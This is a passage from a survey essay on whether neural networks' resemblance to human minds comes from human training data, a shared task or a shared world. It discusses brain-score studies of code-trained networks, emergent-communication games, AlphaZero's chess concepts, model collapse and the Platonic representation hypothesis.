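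The gap is large, but the protein networks' scores are suspiciously low. Untrained transformers usually reach a substantial fraction of a trained network's score, so the protein networks did worse than one would expect if they had learned nothing. This is probably because they could barely process the sentences. A protein network's vocabulary consists mostly of letters for amino acids and has no entry for "dog" or "the". Parra did not include untrained networks in this comparison, so it can't show how much of the shortfall is due to this vocabulary rather than to what the networks failed to learn.

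### English stories and four kinds of code

A second study by the same researcher, *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026), deals with both problems. Parra tested whether a network could learn a brain-like way of handling sentences from computer code. Like natural language, code has nested structure and links between distant elements, and earlier work had found positive brain scores for code-trained networks.

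Parra trained 25 copies of the smallest GPT-2 from random weights, five on each of five collections of text. One was TinyStories, which contains simple stories in English. The others were Python programs, C functions, and the same C functions translated into assembly (elementary instructions for the processor) and into machine code (the numbers the processor runs). People write Python and C and must be able to read them, while a program called a compiler produces assembly and machine code. If brain scores depend on abstract structure, Python should give the highest scores, followed by C, assembly and machine code.

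All the networks used the same vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which covered both English and code, and three untrained copies served as controls. Parra decided in advance to average each network's score over all twelve layers, which ruled out picking the highest-scoring layer afterwards. The table gives these averages as raw correlations, which are comparable only within a row because some recordings are noisier than others.

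| Recordings | Untrained | Code (average of four kinds) | English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira-243: reading sentences on a topic, fMRI | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute2024: reading separate sentences, fMRI | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank2014: listening to stories, fMRI | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko2016: reading word by word, electrodes | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

On Pereira-243, the 243-sentence part of Pereira2018, English-trained networks scored nearly twice as high as the others. Training on code had hardly any effect. Results on Tuckute2024 were similar, in that untrained networks already scored high and only training on English raised scores further. In both cases, the difference between English and code was far too large to be due to chance. The difference between English and no training was about as large, and every English-trained network beat every untrained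 one. But with only three untrained networks, this second difference was not statistically significant after Parra's correction for running twelve tests.

The other two datasets show no reliable advantage for English. In Fedorenko2016, the untrained networks had a marginally higher average than the trained ones. The patients in that study read eight-word sentences one word at a time, so much of what was predictable in their brain responses may have reflected each word's position in the sentence, which an untrained transformer already encodes.

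Parra also looked for the expected order from Python down to machine code in every layer on every set of recordings, and found it in none of the 60 profiles. The Python result is especially informative because the programs contain so many English words. Of the different words in the Pereira sentences, 98% also occurred in the Python collection, compared with 1% in the machine code. Yet both kinds of network scored about the same as untrained ones. Training on English words apparently doesn't raise the score if the words never occur in English sentences.

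### What did the networks get from English?

Parra next replaced every content word in TinyStories (the nouns, verbs and so on) with an invented word, the same one each time, and trained new networks on the result. The invented words kept the originals' patterns of use, so the word for "dog" still appeared with the word for "bark". The new networks' average score on Pereira-243 was 0.115, compared with 0.107 for networks trained on the ordinary stories, a difference small enough to be chance. Familiarity with the particular content words therefore seems to contribute little to the score.

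More surprisingly, the score barely changed when Parra shuffled the words within each sentence or replaced the content words with random words of the same type. Doing both gave the lowest score, 0.096, but only by a small margin. Shuffling destroys most of English grammar, and random replacement destroys most of what the earlier sections traced to human concepts. With only three networks per version, the experiment could have missed a modest drop. Still, if larger experiments give similar scores, a good part of the advantage from English must come from fairly crude properties of the text, such as which words are common and which small words like "the" and "of" accompany them.

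The brain score is therefore a crude way to judge how far human-shaped language explains networks' likeness to human minds. A network might share human-like categories and hierarchical grammar with the brain, but its score could be nearly the same without them.

Another of Parra's experiments bears on how unlike the brain code-trained networks are. A language model first uses a table to convert each token into a vector, which its layers then process. Parra took one network trained on each kind of code and retrained only this table on English. The scores on Pereira-243 rose by 0.028 on average, about half the gap between English and code. The same amount of further training on code raised them by 0.002.

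So part of the code networks' disadvantage came from the difficulty of getting English into them in a usable form. The people in the scanner were reading or listening to English, which favours networks trained on English, regardless of which networks process sequences more like the brain does. Comparing the networks with people reading code would not simply reverse the advantage because, as Parra notes, reading code mainly engages general-purpose areas outside the brain's language network.

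A fairer design would train matched networks on English and on Dutch, retrain their input tables so that each network could process either language, and compare every network with both English and Dutch readers. If a network trained on Dutch matched English readers as well as an English-trained one did, the match would depend on something common to human languages. If each network did clearly better with its own language, that would suggest that the score mostly reflects knowledge of that language.

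The stories are an odd sample of human language because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them, using words that a small child would understand, for Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li's TinyStories collection. The networks in the experiment were therefore learning from the output of other networks that had learned from people, much like the later learners in a chain of iterated learning. GPT-4 learned its English from human text, so the stories still carry a human influence. But they are simpler and more uniform than what people would normally write, and natural text might have given a larger or different advantage. The amount of repetition also varied, as the networks went through the Python collection almost seven times during training but through only about a third of the assembly.

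Within those limits, the result fits the human-data explanation. It also fits the shared-task explanation, because predicting English is much closer to what an English reader does than predicting machine code is. But it counts against a looser version of the shared-task explanation, in which learning to predict any long, structured sequence leads to brain-like representations. Code has plenty of structure, yet these networks were no closer to the brain after learning to predict it than they were with random weights.

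### Grammar first, then a plateau

Parra compared finished networks, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues followed networks through training. They used eight models from the Pythia family, which vary in size by a factor of about 500 but all learned from the same text in the same order. They tested each model at 34 points over 300 billion tokens of training and averaged its scores over five sets of brain recordings.

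The scores stayed at the untrained level for about the first 128 million tokens, then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion and remained level for the rest of training. The rise coincided with progress on tests of grammar, such as choosing the correct sentence from "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". World knowledge and reasoning improved later and kept improving long after the brain scores had levelled off. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the brain's language network deals mainly with the form of language, while other parts of the brain handle reasoning and knowledge of the world.

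This is plausible and fits evidence from patients who lose language after brain damage but can still do arithmetic. The timing alone is weaker evidence, because a network learns many things early in training, including how common each word is. Given Parra's shuffled stories, grammar may not be the early learning that matters.

The link between brain scores and next-word prediction did not last either. Early in training, networks that predicted better also matched the brain better, but this relation faded after about 2 billion tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues connect the change with language models overtaking people at guessing the next word. The decline among Caucheteux and King's most accurate networks looks like an early sign of the same effect.

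According to a strong shared-task explanation, there is only one good way to predict language, and the brain uses it. Networks should then come ever closer to the brain as they improve, but they kept improving without coming closer. Defenders could reply that these scores cover only the language areas, and that later progress might bring networks closer to other parts of the brain. They could also say that a network that predicts text better than any human is no longer doing the human task.

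*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) directly changed how well language models match the brain, by training them to become worse at predicting brain recordings while keeping their ability to model language. These models did worse on a range of linguistic tests than control models given comparable training that kept their match with the brain. Training models to match the brain more closely improved their results.

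This would be hard to explain if brain scores reflected only timing and word position. The activity that predicts the brain must overlap with activity that the network uses for language. But this doesn't show where the overlap comes from. A reader's brain responses and a network's representations both carry information about the English sentence, so removing all the network activity that predicts the brain responses is likely to damage the network's representation of the sentence.

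### When networks agree with each other

In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini and colleagues try to explain why networks match brains. They chose some sentences that different language models represent similarly and others that the models represent differently. The models were better at predicting brain responses to the first group. The researchers found the same with images, and they conclude that networks match brains because capable networks and brains converge on the same representations.

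Vision research has produced a similar result. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) found a set of dimensions shared by image networks with different designs, tasks and training data. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions hardly affected its similarity to the brain. This may also help explain why a network's design makes little difference to its match with the brain, a finding that *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports too. But that paper rejects strong claims of universality, because perceptual systems also differ systematically.

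For language models, the human-data explanation is an obvious alternative to convergence. Different models train on much of the same text, so the features they share may be the ones most strongly present in it. We would expect shared features to match the brain best under either explanation.

Parra's networks show that networks can agree with each other without being brain-like. Networks trained on machine code from different random weights had representations almost as similar to each other (CKA 0.86) as those trained on English (0.90). Yet they had all reduced the sentences to about three dimensions of variation, and their brain scores were no better than those of untrained networks. Agreement between networks can thus come from their shared training data and have nothing to do with the brain. Hosseini and colleagues might answer that they are talking about networks that perform well on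 natural data, which machine-code networks reading English do not. But natural language data is itself produced by people.

In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, the largest study claiming convergence, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 630 networks. They found that networks that performed better matched the brain more closely, with a correlation between performance and match of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for image networks. The match also rose earlier in training than performance did, so they suggested that brain-like representations might be a necessary step towards higher abilities. In the 2026 version, they describe those representations more cautiously, as a correlate of learning that emerges early.

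Only 36 of the 630 networks were language models. Shen and colleagues measured the match using CKA, which AlKhamissi and colleagues had found unreliable on recordings of people processing language. CKA gave similar scores whether a network received the real sentences or random tokens, and it gave untrained networks higher scores than trained ones. That may be less of a problem here, because each of the four participants had responded to nearly 25,000 items.

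Those items were photographs, though, and nobody in the scanner was reading or listening to anything. The 2026 version says that the language results therefore concern the meaning of what people saw. The language models received captions instead of the photographs. In each caption, another person had described what seemed worth mentioning in the picture, and a more capable language model may just extract more information from those descriptions.

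## Networks that learn without human language

Every language model has learned from human text, so none can show whether a network would reach human-like solutions without it. Researchers in emergent communication therefore study networks that have never encountered a human language and must create their own signals. In *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, Galke and Raviv (2024) recommend this approach because they think most of the known similarities between large language models and people can be explained by training on human data.

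In the usual set-up, two networks play a game. One, the speaker, receives an input, such as an object, and produces a string of symbols. The other, the listener, receives only the string and has to guess the input. Both networks start with random weights, so the first strings mean nothing. Training makes successful strings and guesses more likely, and over many rounds the strings acquire meanings. The networks that developed efficient colour names played a game of this kind.

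### Long words for common things

Common words tend to be short in every language that linguists have studied. This is Zipf's law of abbreviation, named after the linguist George Zipf, who thought it saved speakers effort. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, tested whether neural networks would follow it. The speaker network had to name 1,000 inputs, the most common of which came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. In the version most like human writing, it had 40 symbols and could produce strings of up to 30 symbols.

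The networks learned to communicate almost perfectly, but they gave the most common inputs the longest strings, the reverse of the human pattern. Weighted by how often each input occurred, the strings averaged 29.4 symbols, compared with 3.7 for English words and 2.3 for the most efficient code possible.

To find the cause, Chaabouni and colleagues examined networks before training. Untrained speakers produced symbols at random, with no bias toward long strings. But the long strings that trained speakers used produced more distinct patterns of activity in untrained listeners than English words did, so listeners could tell them apart more easily. Because nothing penalised length, training favoured long strings. When the researchers added a penalty for each symbol, the average length fell to 7.2 symbols and common inputs received shorter strings than rare ones. If the penalty was too high,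 the networks never learned to communicate.

In an experiment by Kanwal and others, cited by Chaabouni and colleagues, people also preferred longer words when length took no extra effort. Common words therefore seem to be short because speaking takes effort, not because of anything peculiar to human minds. A language model makes no such effort, and its common words are short because those in its training text are, as the human-data explanation predicts.

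### Effort, impatience and newcomers

*LazImpa* (Rita et al., 2020) combined a "lazy" speaker, penalized for long messages, with an "impatient" listener, trained to identify the input as early as possible. Together they developed an efficient code. Galke and Raviv discuss this and two other cases in which networks behaved like people only after researchers added a constraint.

Networks don't reliably develop compositional languages, and in early experiments networks with other kinds of code handled new inputs just as well. The most reliable remedy is to periodically reset some networks to random weights, so that the language has to be one that new networks can learn. Resetting has the same effect as adding a new generation in iterated learning. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) also attributes the conventions that networks develop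 to cultural evolution. Part of the original puzzle, however, came from how researchers measured compositionality. Conklin and Smith found that the usual measure underrates a compositional language if it has several signals for the same meaning.

The other case is community size. Larger groups of people create more systematic languages, but larger groups of networks did so only when researchers made the networks differ from one another or had each network both speak and listen.

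Languages can show who did what to whom through word endings or word order. Latin nouns have endings that do this, so word order is fairly free, whereas English has few such endings and relies on order. Galke and Raviv report that communicating networks develop this trade-off without any added constraint.

Researchers who know which pattern they are looking for can keep adding constraints until it appears. This shows that the constraints are enough to produce the pattern in networks, but not that they produced it in people. The case for effort is stronger than most because the experiment with people supports it independently. However, *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) reports that networks' codes still often differ from human language in length, compositionality and other properties.

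### When networks keep related words together

Networks tend to learn a language faster if its related words stand close together, but this doesn't show whether they would produce such word orders themselves. An earlier experiment by Chaabouni and others suggested that they would. However, its networks received each meaning as a sequence, so they may simply have kept the words in the order of the input. In *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations*, Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by presenting meanings without any order.

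Their networks first learned a miniature language in which two word orders were equally common, then used it to describe scenes to each other. Every noun had one form as a subject and another as an object, so both orders were unambiguous. In each scene, one of the two nouns came with a long description, such as "by frozen river". The table shows the orders in two such languages, with the total distance from the verb to the two nouns.

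| Language | Order | Example | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb first | Short phrase, then long | chase Tom Jerry by frozen river | 3 |
| Verb first | Long phrase, then short | chase Jerry by frozen river Tom | 6 |
| Verb last | Short phrase, then long | Tom frozen river by Jerry chase | 6 |
| Verb last | Long phrase, then short | frozen river by Jerry Tom chase | 3 |

To keep dependencies short, a speaker has to begin with the short phrase in the first language and with the long phrase in the second. People do roughly this. English speakers tend to put long phrases last, while Japanese puts its verbs at the end and its speakers tend to put long phrases first.

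In the first experiment, the long description sometimes belonged to the subject and sometimes to the object. After learning the language, the networks used both orders equally often, as in their training examples. Once they began to communicate, each of the 20 speakers settled on one order, always subject first or always object first. About half of their sentences therefore still had long dependencies. To shorten them all, the speakers would have had to vary the order depending on which phrase was long. In an earlier study, people who learned a similar miniature language did shift towards shorter dependencies.

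In the second experiment, only the subject had a long description, so a speaker could keep to one order and still have short dependencies. Speakers of the verb-first language chose the order with short dependencies 89% of the time, but speakers of the verb-last language came to prefer the order with long ones. In both cases, they had learned to put the short phrase first. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is easier for a network that produces one word at a time, but they did not examine the networks' internal activity. Hiding some words from the listener, or giving the speaker a smaller network, did not produce a preference for short dependencies in the verb-last language.

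The third experiment used an impatient listener, which guessed the whole scene after every word. The speaker's reward was the average over these guesses. The impatient listener raised the share of short dependencies by 35 percentage points in the verb-first language and by 48 in the verb-last one, compared with an ordinary listener. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the verb and its two nouns are close together, the listener can work out sooner who did what to whom.

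This fits the idea that people keep related words together because they have to interpret speech as they hear it. But the result comes only from the simplest kind of recurrent network. A more advanced recurrent network failed to communicate reliably with impatient listeners, and the researchers did not get transformers to work in their set-up. Training with impatient listeners also failed on the mixed scenes of the first experiment, so it is unclear whether impatience would outweigh the networks' tendency to settle on one order.

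### What appears without human-like constraints

| Human-like feature | In the basic game | What produces or strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient colour names | Appears, given a human colour map | Learning from earlier networks |
| Trade-off between word order and endings | Appears | Nothing further needed |
| Short signals for common meanings | Reversed | A cost for length |
| Compositional signals | Unreliable | Replacing networks with beginners |
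| More systematic languages in larger groups | Absent | Varied networks, or networks that both speak and listen |
| Short dependencies | Only if the verb comes first | A listener that guesses after every word |

The basic game rewards networks only for being understood. Most of the features it fails to produce depend on other pressures that matter in human conversation, such as the effort of speaking and the need for children to learn the language. Supporters of the shared-task explanation could count these pressures as part of the task, but a language model's basic training doesn't include them. It doesn't penalize long words, and there is no listener who might lose patience. If a model still shows the features that depend on these pressures, it most likely got them from its training text.

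### Chess without human games

The networks in these games are small, and their languages are far simpler than ours. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is a better test of what a highly capable network learns without human data. It plays chess better than any person, although it started with only random weights and the rules, and trained only by playing against itself. For each position, its network estimates who will win and how promising each move is, and a search program uses these estimates to look ahead. Training adjusts the network's estimates to match the moves the search favoured and the final result of the game.

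McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, chose the program because other networks might have learned human concepts only because they were trained on human data. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the values of many human concepts, such as how freely the pieces can move, in each position. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program that evaluates positions using rules its developers wrote. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves. They then tried to predict each value from a weighted sum of the network's activity, much as researchers do to calculate a brain score.

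Early in training, the network's activity barely predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position, but after 64,000 of a million training steps, it accounted for more than 75% of the variation in that score. Many other concepts became easier to predict starting around step 32,000, and a second network trained from scratch developed in much the same way. The network's activity also showed whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. The network's estimate of who would win at first depended mainly on which pieces each side had, and king safety and piece mobility became important only later.

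Human games can't explain these similarities, because AlphaZero never trained on any. The match with Stockfish's overall score is the least surprising, since any strong player has to know who is winning. King safety and mobility are better evidence for the shared-task explanation, because a player could conceivably judge positions well without considering the same things people do. AlphaZero shows that a network can develop something like a concept of king safety by playing, but a language model may still have picked up its concept from chess books.

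The match is also incomplete. McGrath and colleagues could not find some concepts in the network, many of them to do with pawns. As training went on, the later layers became worse at predicting how Stockfish values the pieces. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that the early layers of a transformer that plays at grandmaster level encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers with only 50 to 65%. In both cases, the later layers may still contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up.

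Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They searched the network's activity for candidates and kept those that were absent from human games and could be taught to another network. Four grandmasters then tried chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%. Four players are a small sample, and some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles.

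If the gains are real, people had not found every useful concept in chess despite centuries of expert play. Two good players can therefore share many concepts but not all. The grandmasters' progress suggests that people could understand the concepts they had missed. However, Schut and colleagues had already removed the concepts that were hard to teach, so their method would probably miss any that are beyond human understanding.

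Chess is an imperfect test because people invented it and changed its rules over the centuries, presumably keeping the versions they could follow and enjoyed playing. A game in which human ideas such as threats and safety were useless might never have become popular. People therefore shaped chess, as they shaped language, even though AlphaZero trained without human games. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik has used AlphaZero to test altered rules, but a person chose those too. Games with randomly generated rules would be a stricter test. Researchers could compare the concepts that people and networks develop while learning such games, including ones that people find hopelessly difficult.

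### When models learn from models

Chatbots now write a lot of the text that people read, and some of it ends up in the training data of later models. Each model may then learn from the output of an earlier one, as in iterated learning. If this goes on long enough, networks' inductive biases could replace people's as the main influence on the language.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested this with two language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on 50,000 passages, had it write 50,000 new ones, and used those to train the next generation. Every generation started from the same original model, so only the text passed from one to the next. They continued for ten generations and ran each version of the experiment five times.

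To measure drift, they tracked how often 200 English verbs appeared in regular forms, and made similar measurements in German and Turkish. They measured compositionality by checking whether English sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structures. In one version of the experiment, a larger language model kept only the 70% of passages that did best on tests of whether a reader could use them, for example to answer questions about their content.

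| Measure | Starting text | Generation 3 | Generation 10 | Generation 10 with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forms, English | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Regular forms, German | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Regular forms, Turkish | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Compositionality, English | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Irregular English verb forms became 42.7% less common. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" mostly survived. This matches the explanation of why the most common English verbs are irregular. Among 50 sentence patterns, the rarest quarter kept only 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "It was Mia who threw the letter away" disappeared early, while simple statements lasted. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It*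 (2026) also found uneven changes, with surface markers becoming more common and deep syntax dying out.

Compositionality rose and then fell, whereas simple deterioration would have produced only a fall. Guo and colleagues explain the pattern as they would in a chain of people. Learning at first makes a language more systematic, but if nobody has to understand the language, it also loses useful distinctions. When they started with artificial text that was already completely regular, compositionality again rose slightly before it fell, and ended at almost the same level. Keeping a random 70% of the passages did not help, so the filter worked because of which passages it kept. It had the same role as the filter in the alien-language experiment.

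Part of the bias in these chains came from outside the networks. Both original models had been trained on huge amounts of human text, and every generation started from them again. Their bias towards regular verbs may therefore come partly from English, in which most verbs are regular. The procedure for choosing each next word also excluded the least likely options, which would make rare forms rarer whatever the models' own bias. Starting every generation from random weights would isolate the networks' bias much better. The chains of simple networks that Jarvis and colleagues analysed come closer to this, though they passed on labels instead of a language.

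The loss of rare forms has practical consequences. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, argues that technology is beginning to take over from people in selecting which parts of a language survive, and that it tends to reduce variety. In her earlier experiments, translation systems trained repeatedly on machine-made text lost the word *présidentes* (female presidents), which is rare but which French speakers need.

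Future language models could become less like people in some respects because people wrote less of their training text. If this drift increased with the proportion of model-written text, it would also be evidence that the earlier resemblance came from human data. The drift is not inevitable, since Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoid collapse if the original human text stays in the training data alongside the model-written text.

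## Does the shared structure come from the world or from the human record?

If a network trained only on photographs organizes its representations of things much as a language model does, human language can't fully explain the likeness. Such comparisons are the main evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the best-known version of the view that the shared structure comes from the world.

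*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that things cast on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows. Both come from the same events, so networks that learn enough from either should end up with similar representations of those events.

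### Ten nearest neighbours

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For a picture of a lighthouse, for example, they would find the ten pictures closest to it in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model. If three of those captions belonged to any of those ten pictures, the lighthouse would score 0.3. The average score over all 1,024 items measures how much the two models agree. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

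Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, and agreement was also higher for better vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. But agreement between vision and language reached only 0.16, meaning that fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours were the same. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

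"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three causes of convergence. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them, which is the contravariance principle again. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow. None of these causes requires the data to record reality faithfully, so they would also push networks towards whatever structure people had put into the data.

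Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world where every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share a picture or a sentence. Any two events then occur together equally often in pictures and in text, so networks that learn from co-occurrence arrive at the same table of PMI values. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a similar theorem for JEPAs, a newer kind of network. If two kinds of data show the same world, and the training examples in each link the same states of that world, separately trained networks learn the same representation up to a rotation.

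These proofs require a common source, but it doesn't have to be the physical world. Huh and colleagues say that an "event" can be any variable that indexes the observations, with no further physical meaning. If photographers and writers both worked from the world as people perceive it, the mathematics would be the same.

Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that some information can't be fully translated between words and images. No sentence fully conveys a total solar eclipse, for example, and no photograph shows that someone believes in freedom of speech. They also mention a "sociological bias", a form of the selection by researchers discussed earlier. Developers often want systems that reason as people do, which could make networks human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

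### Correcting for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues looked for agreement that would appear even between models with nothing in common. Larger models have more units in each layer, which raises scores on measures such as CKA even for unrelated representations when the models are compared on few items. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 such pairs, any of which could score high by chance. Both effects could make agreement seem to grow with model size.

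To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the items so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and computed the best match again. Many repetitions gave the range of scores that chance produces. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero when the original score s is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

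Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures and captions. The correlation between the language model's ability and the pair's agreement, as measured by CKA, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. Better language models still agree more with vision models about which items are close together, but there is much less evidence that the overall arrangements are converging. Even among close neighbours, the distances did not match. Gröger and colleagues call their more modest version the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

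The correction may remove too much. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that for one family of language models, the correction changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85, which would mean that larger models agree less with vision models. They attribute this to correcting the best match over all layers, because the chance level of that maximum also depends on the model. When they compared fixed layers, halfway through or at the end, the trend kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, which seems right.

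### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

The nearest-neighbour result has a different weakness. In a small and varied collection, the pictures nearest to a car may just be the only other vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) started from the same 1,024 items but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. Agreement between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. In the larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same model of car.

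Part of this drop comes from the test itself. The ten nearest items are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 but only one in 1.5 million of a collection of 15 million, so the larger collection requires far finer distinctions. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% in every collection, agreement stayed about the same. Shi and colleagues also attribute the drop at least partly to this change of scale. But in the same large collections, agreement fell far less between two vision models or between two language models, so models of the same kind make similar fine distinctions that differ from those of the other kind.

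Better descriptions only partly close the gap. Koepke and colleagues had Gemini describe photographs at various lengths, up to 500 words, and agreement stopped rising between 100 and 250 words. It reached 83 to 92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, which mainly reflects the broadest differences between items, but only 51 to 58% when measured by RSA, which takes in the full ordering of distances. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that such gaps will persist at any scale, because things that are similar in pictures may not be similar in text. It therefore rejects full convergence but accepts that partial agreement is likely.

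Researchers also disagree about whether language models are still growing more similar to vision models. When Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the Wikipedia captions, the newest ones did not continue the earlier trend, in which similarity rose with scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) recovered the trend by using detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. Across 21 language models, similarity to a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on a general knowledge test, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so a caption's quality seems to matter more than its length. Similarity was not significantly correlated with skill at arithmetic problems.

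With the detailed captions, agreement between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, while agreement between models of the same kind was about 0.5. The true agreement between vision and language may be higher, since any single caption also reflects arbitrary choices of wording, and *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) notes that studies generally do not correct for this noise. Vision and language models clearly have something in common, mostly at the level of broad categories.

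### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. Their untrained models had higher CKA scores than the trained ones. The nearest-neighbour scores were also higher for the untrained models (0.592, against 0.435 for the trained ones), so training had made the models less similar.

The trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If models were converging on reality, we would expect the opposite. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones, as the shared-task explanation predicts. Usama and Chang suggest that there are only a few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to do similar things.

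Their scores are not corrected for chance, and all their models process text. Two untrained transformers that receive the same text may have similar representations because both reflect crude properties such as its length. A vision model and a language model receive different inputs, so a shared design can't explain their similarity as easily. The result is a good reason to distrust raw similarity scores between language models, but a much weaker reason to distrust comparisons of pictures with captions.

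### Who took the photographs?

If vision and language models agree about broad categories, the agreement may not come from the world alone, because people made both sets of data. Ramidi and Scharp point out that ordinary cameras record only the light that human eyes can detect, with wavelengths of roughly 380 to 780 nanometres. People usually hold cameras at eye level, and image compression throws away details that people would not notice. Microphones and audio formats suit the range of human hearing, and stereo suits listeners with two ears. People also photograph what interests them, and tend to centre whatever they would name in the caption.

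In the causal diagram for language models, arrows ran to text from both the world and human minds. Photographs need both arrows too, because people choose what to photograph. Agreement between vision and language models could therefore come from the world or from the people who selected and recorded parts of it. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures makes the record much broader, but people also designed the instruments that produce these data, and used their theories to decide what was worth measuring.

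Colour shows how people could produce such an agreement. Huh and colleagues mapped colours by how often they occur together in small photographs. This map roughly matched the one from text, and both resembled human colour perception. Huh and colleagues treat the match as a case of two kinds of data leading to one reality. But cameras store amounts of red, green and blue to suit human eyes, so human vision influenced the photographs as well as the text. The match therefore can't show that colours would be arranged this way for a creature with different eyes.

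Some shared structure can't come directly from the world. Ramidi and Scharp use the example of dragons. In networks trained on English, "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster". The Portuguese word has the corresponding neighbours, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. Since there are no dragons, this structure must come from the people who told the stories and painted the pictures. They think shared structure in general reflects patterns in how people experience the world, but they reject the further claim that it captures reality at its most fundamental level.

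*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the same difficulty on philosophical grounds, arguing that correlations between models can't settle what their representations are about. Suppose part of a network becomes active for every photograph of a dog. It might represent dogs, or dogs as people like to photograph them. If the two always occur together in the data, comparing the network with another trained on similar pictures won't show which one it represents.

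### Molecules and smells

Defenders of the shared-world explanation can reply that by choosing what to record, people determine which part of the world a network learns about, but the world determines what there is to learn. A photographer who decides to photograph a dog doesn't decide how many legs it has. Ramidi and Scharp quote the researcher Anders Søgaard's similar point that "mountain" and "trail" appear together in text because hikers come across them together. To test this reply, researchers need data about things that people can't perceive.

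Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models that process molecules, materials or proteins. Some read molecules as strings of letters in a notation chemists use. Others receive the positions of atoms in three dimensions and learn to predict energies and forces, which nobody can see or feel at that scale. The representations of these two kinds of model agreed more than those of the best pairs of vision and language models had. The agreement was nearly twice as strong between models that read protein sequences and models that process protein structures. The better a model of materials was at predicting energy, the closer its representations were to those of the best model.

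Human senses can hardly explain these results, so they support the shared-world explanation. But the results are less independent of people than they look. For the small molecules in the test, the strings and the atomic positions contain nearly the same information, as Edamadaka and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the models had also learned from the same simulated data, and training data affected their similarity more than the models' design did.

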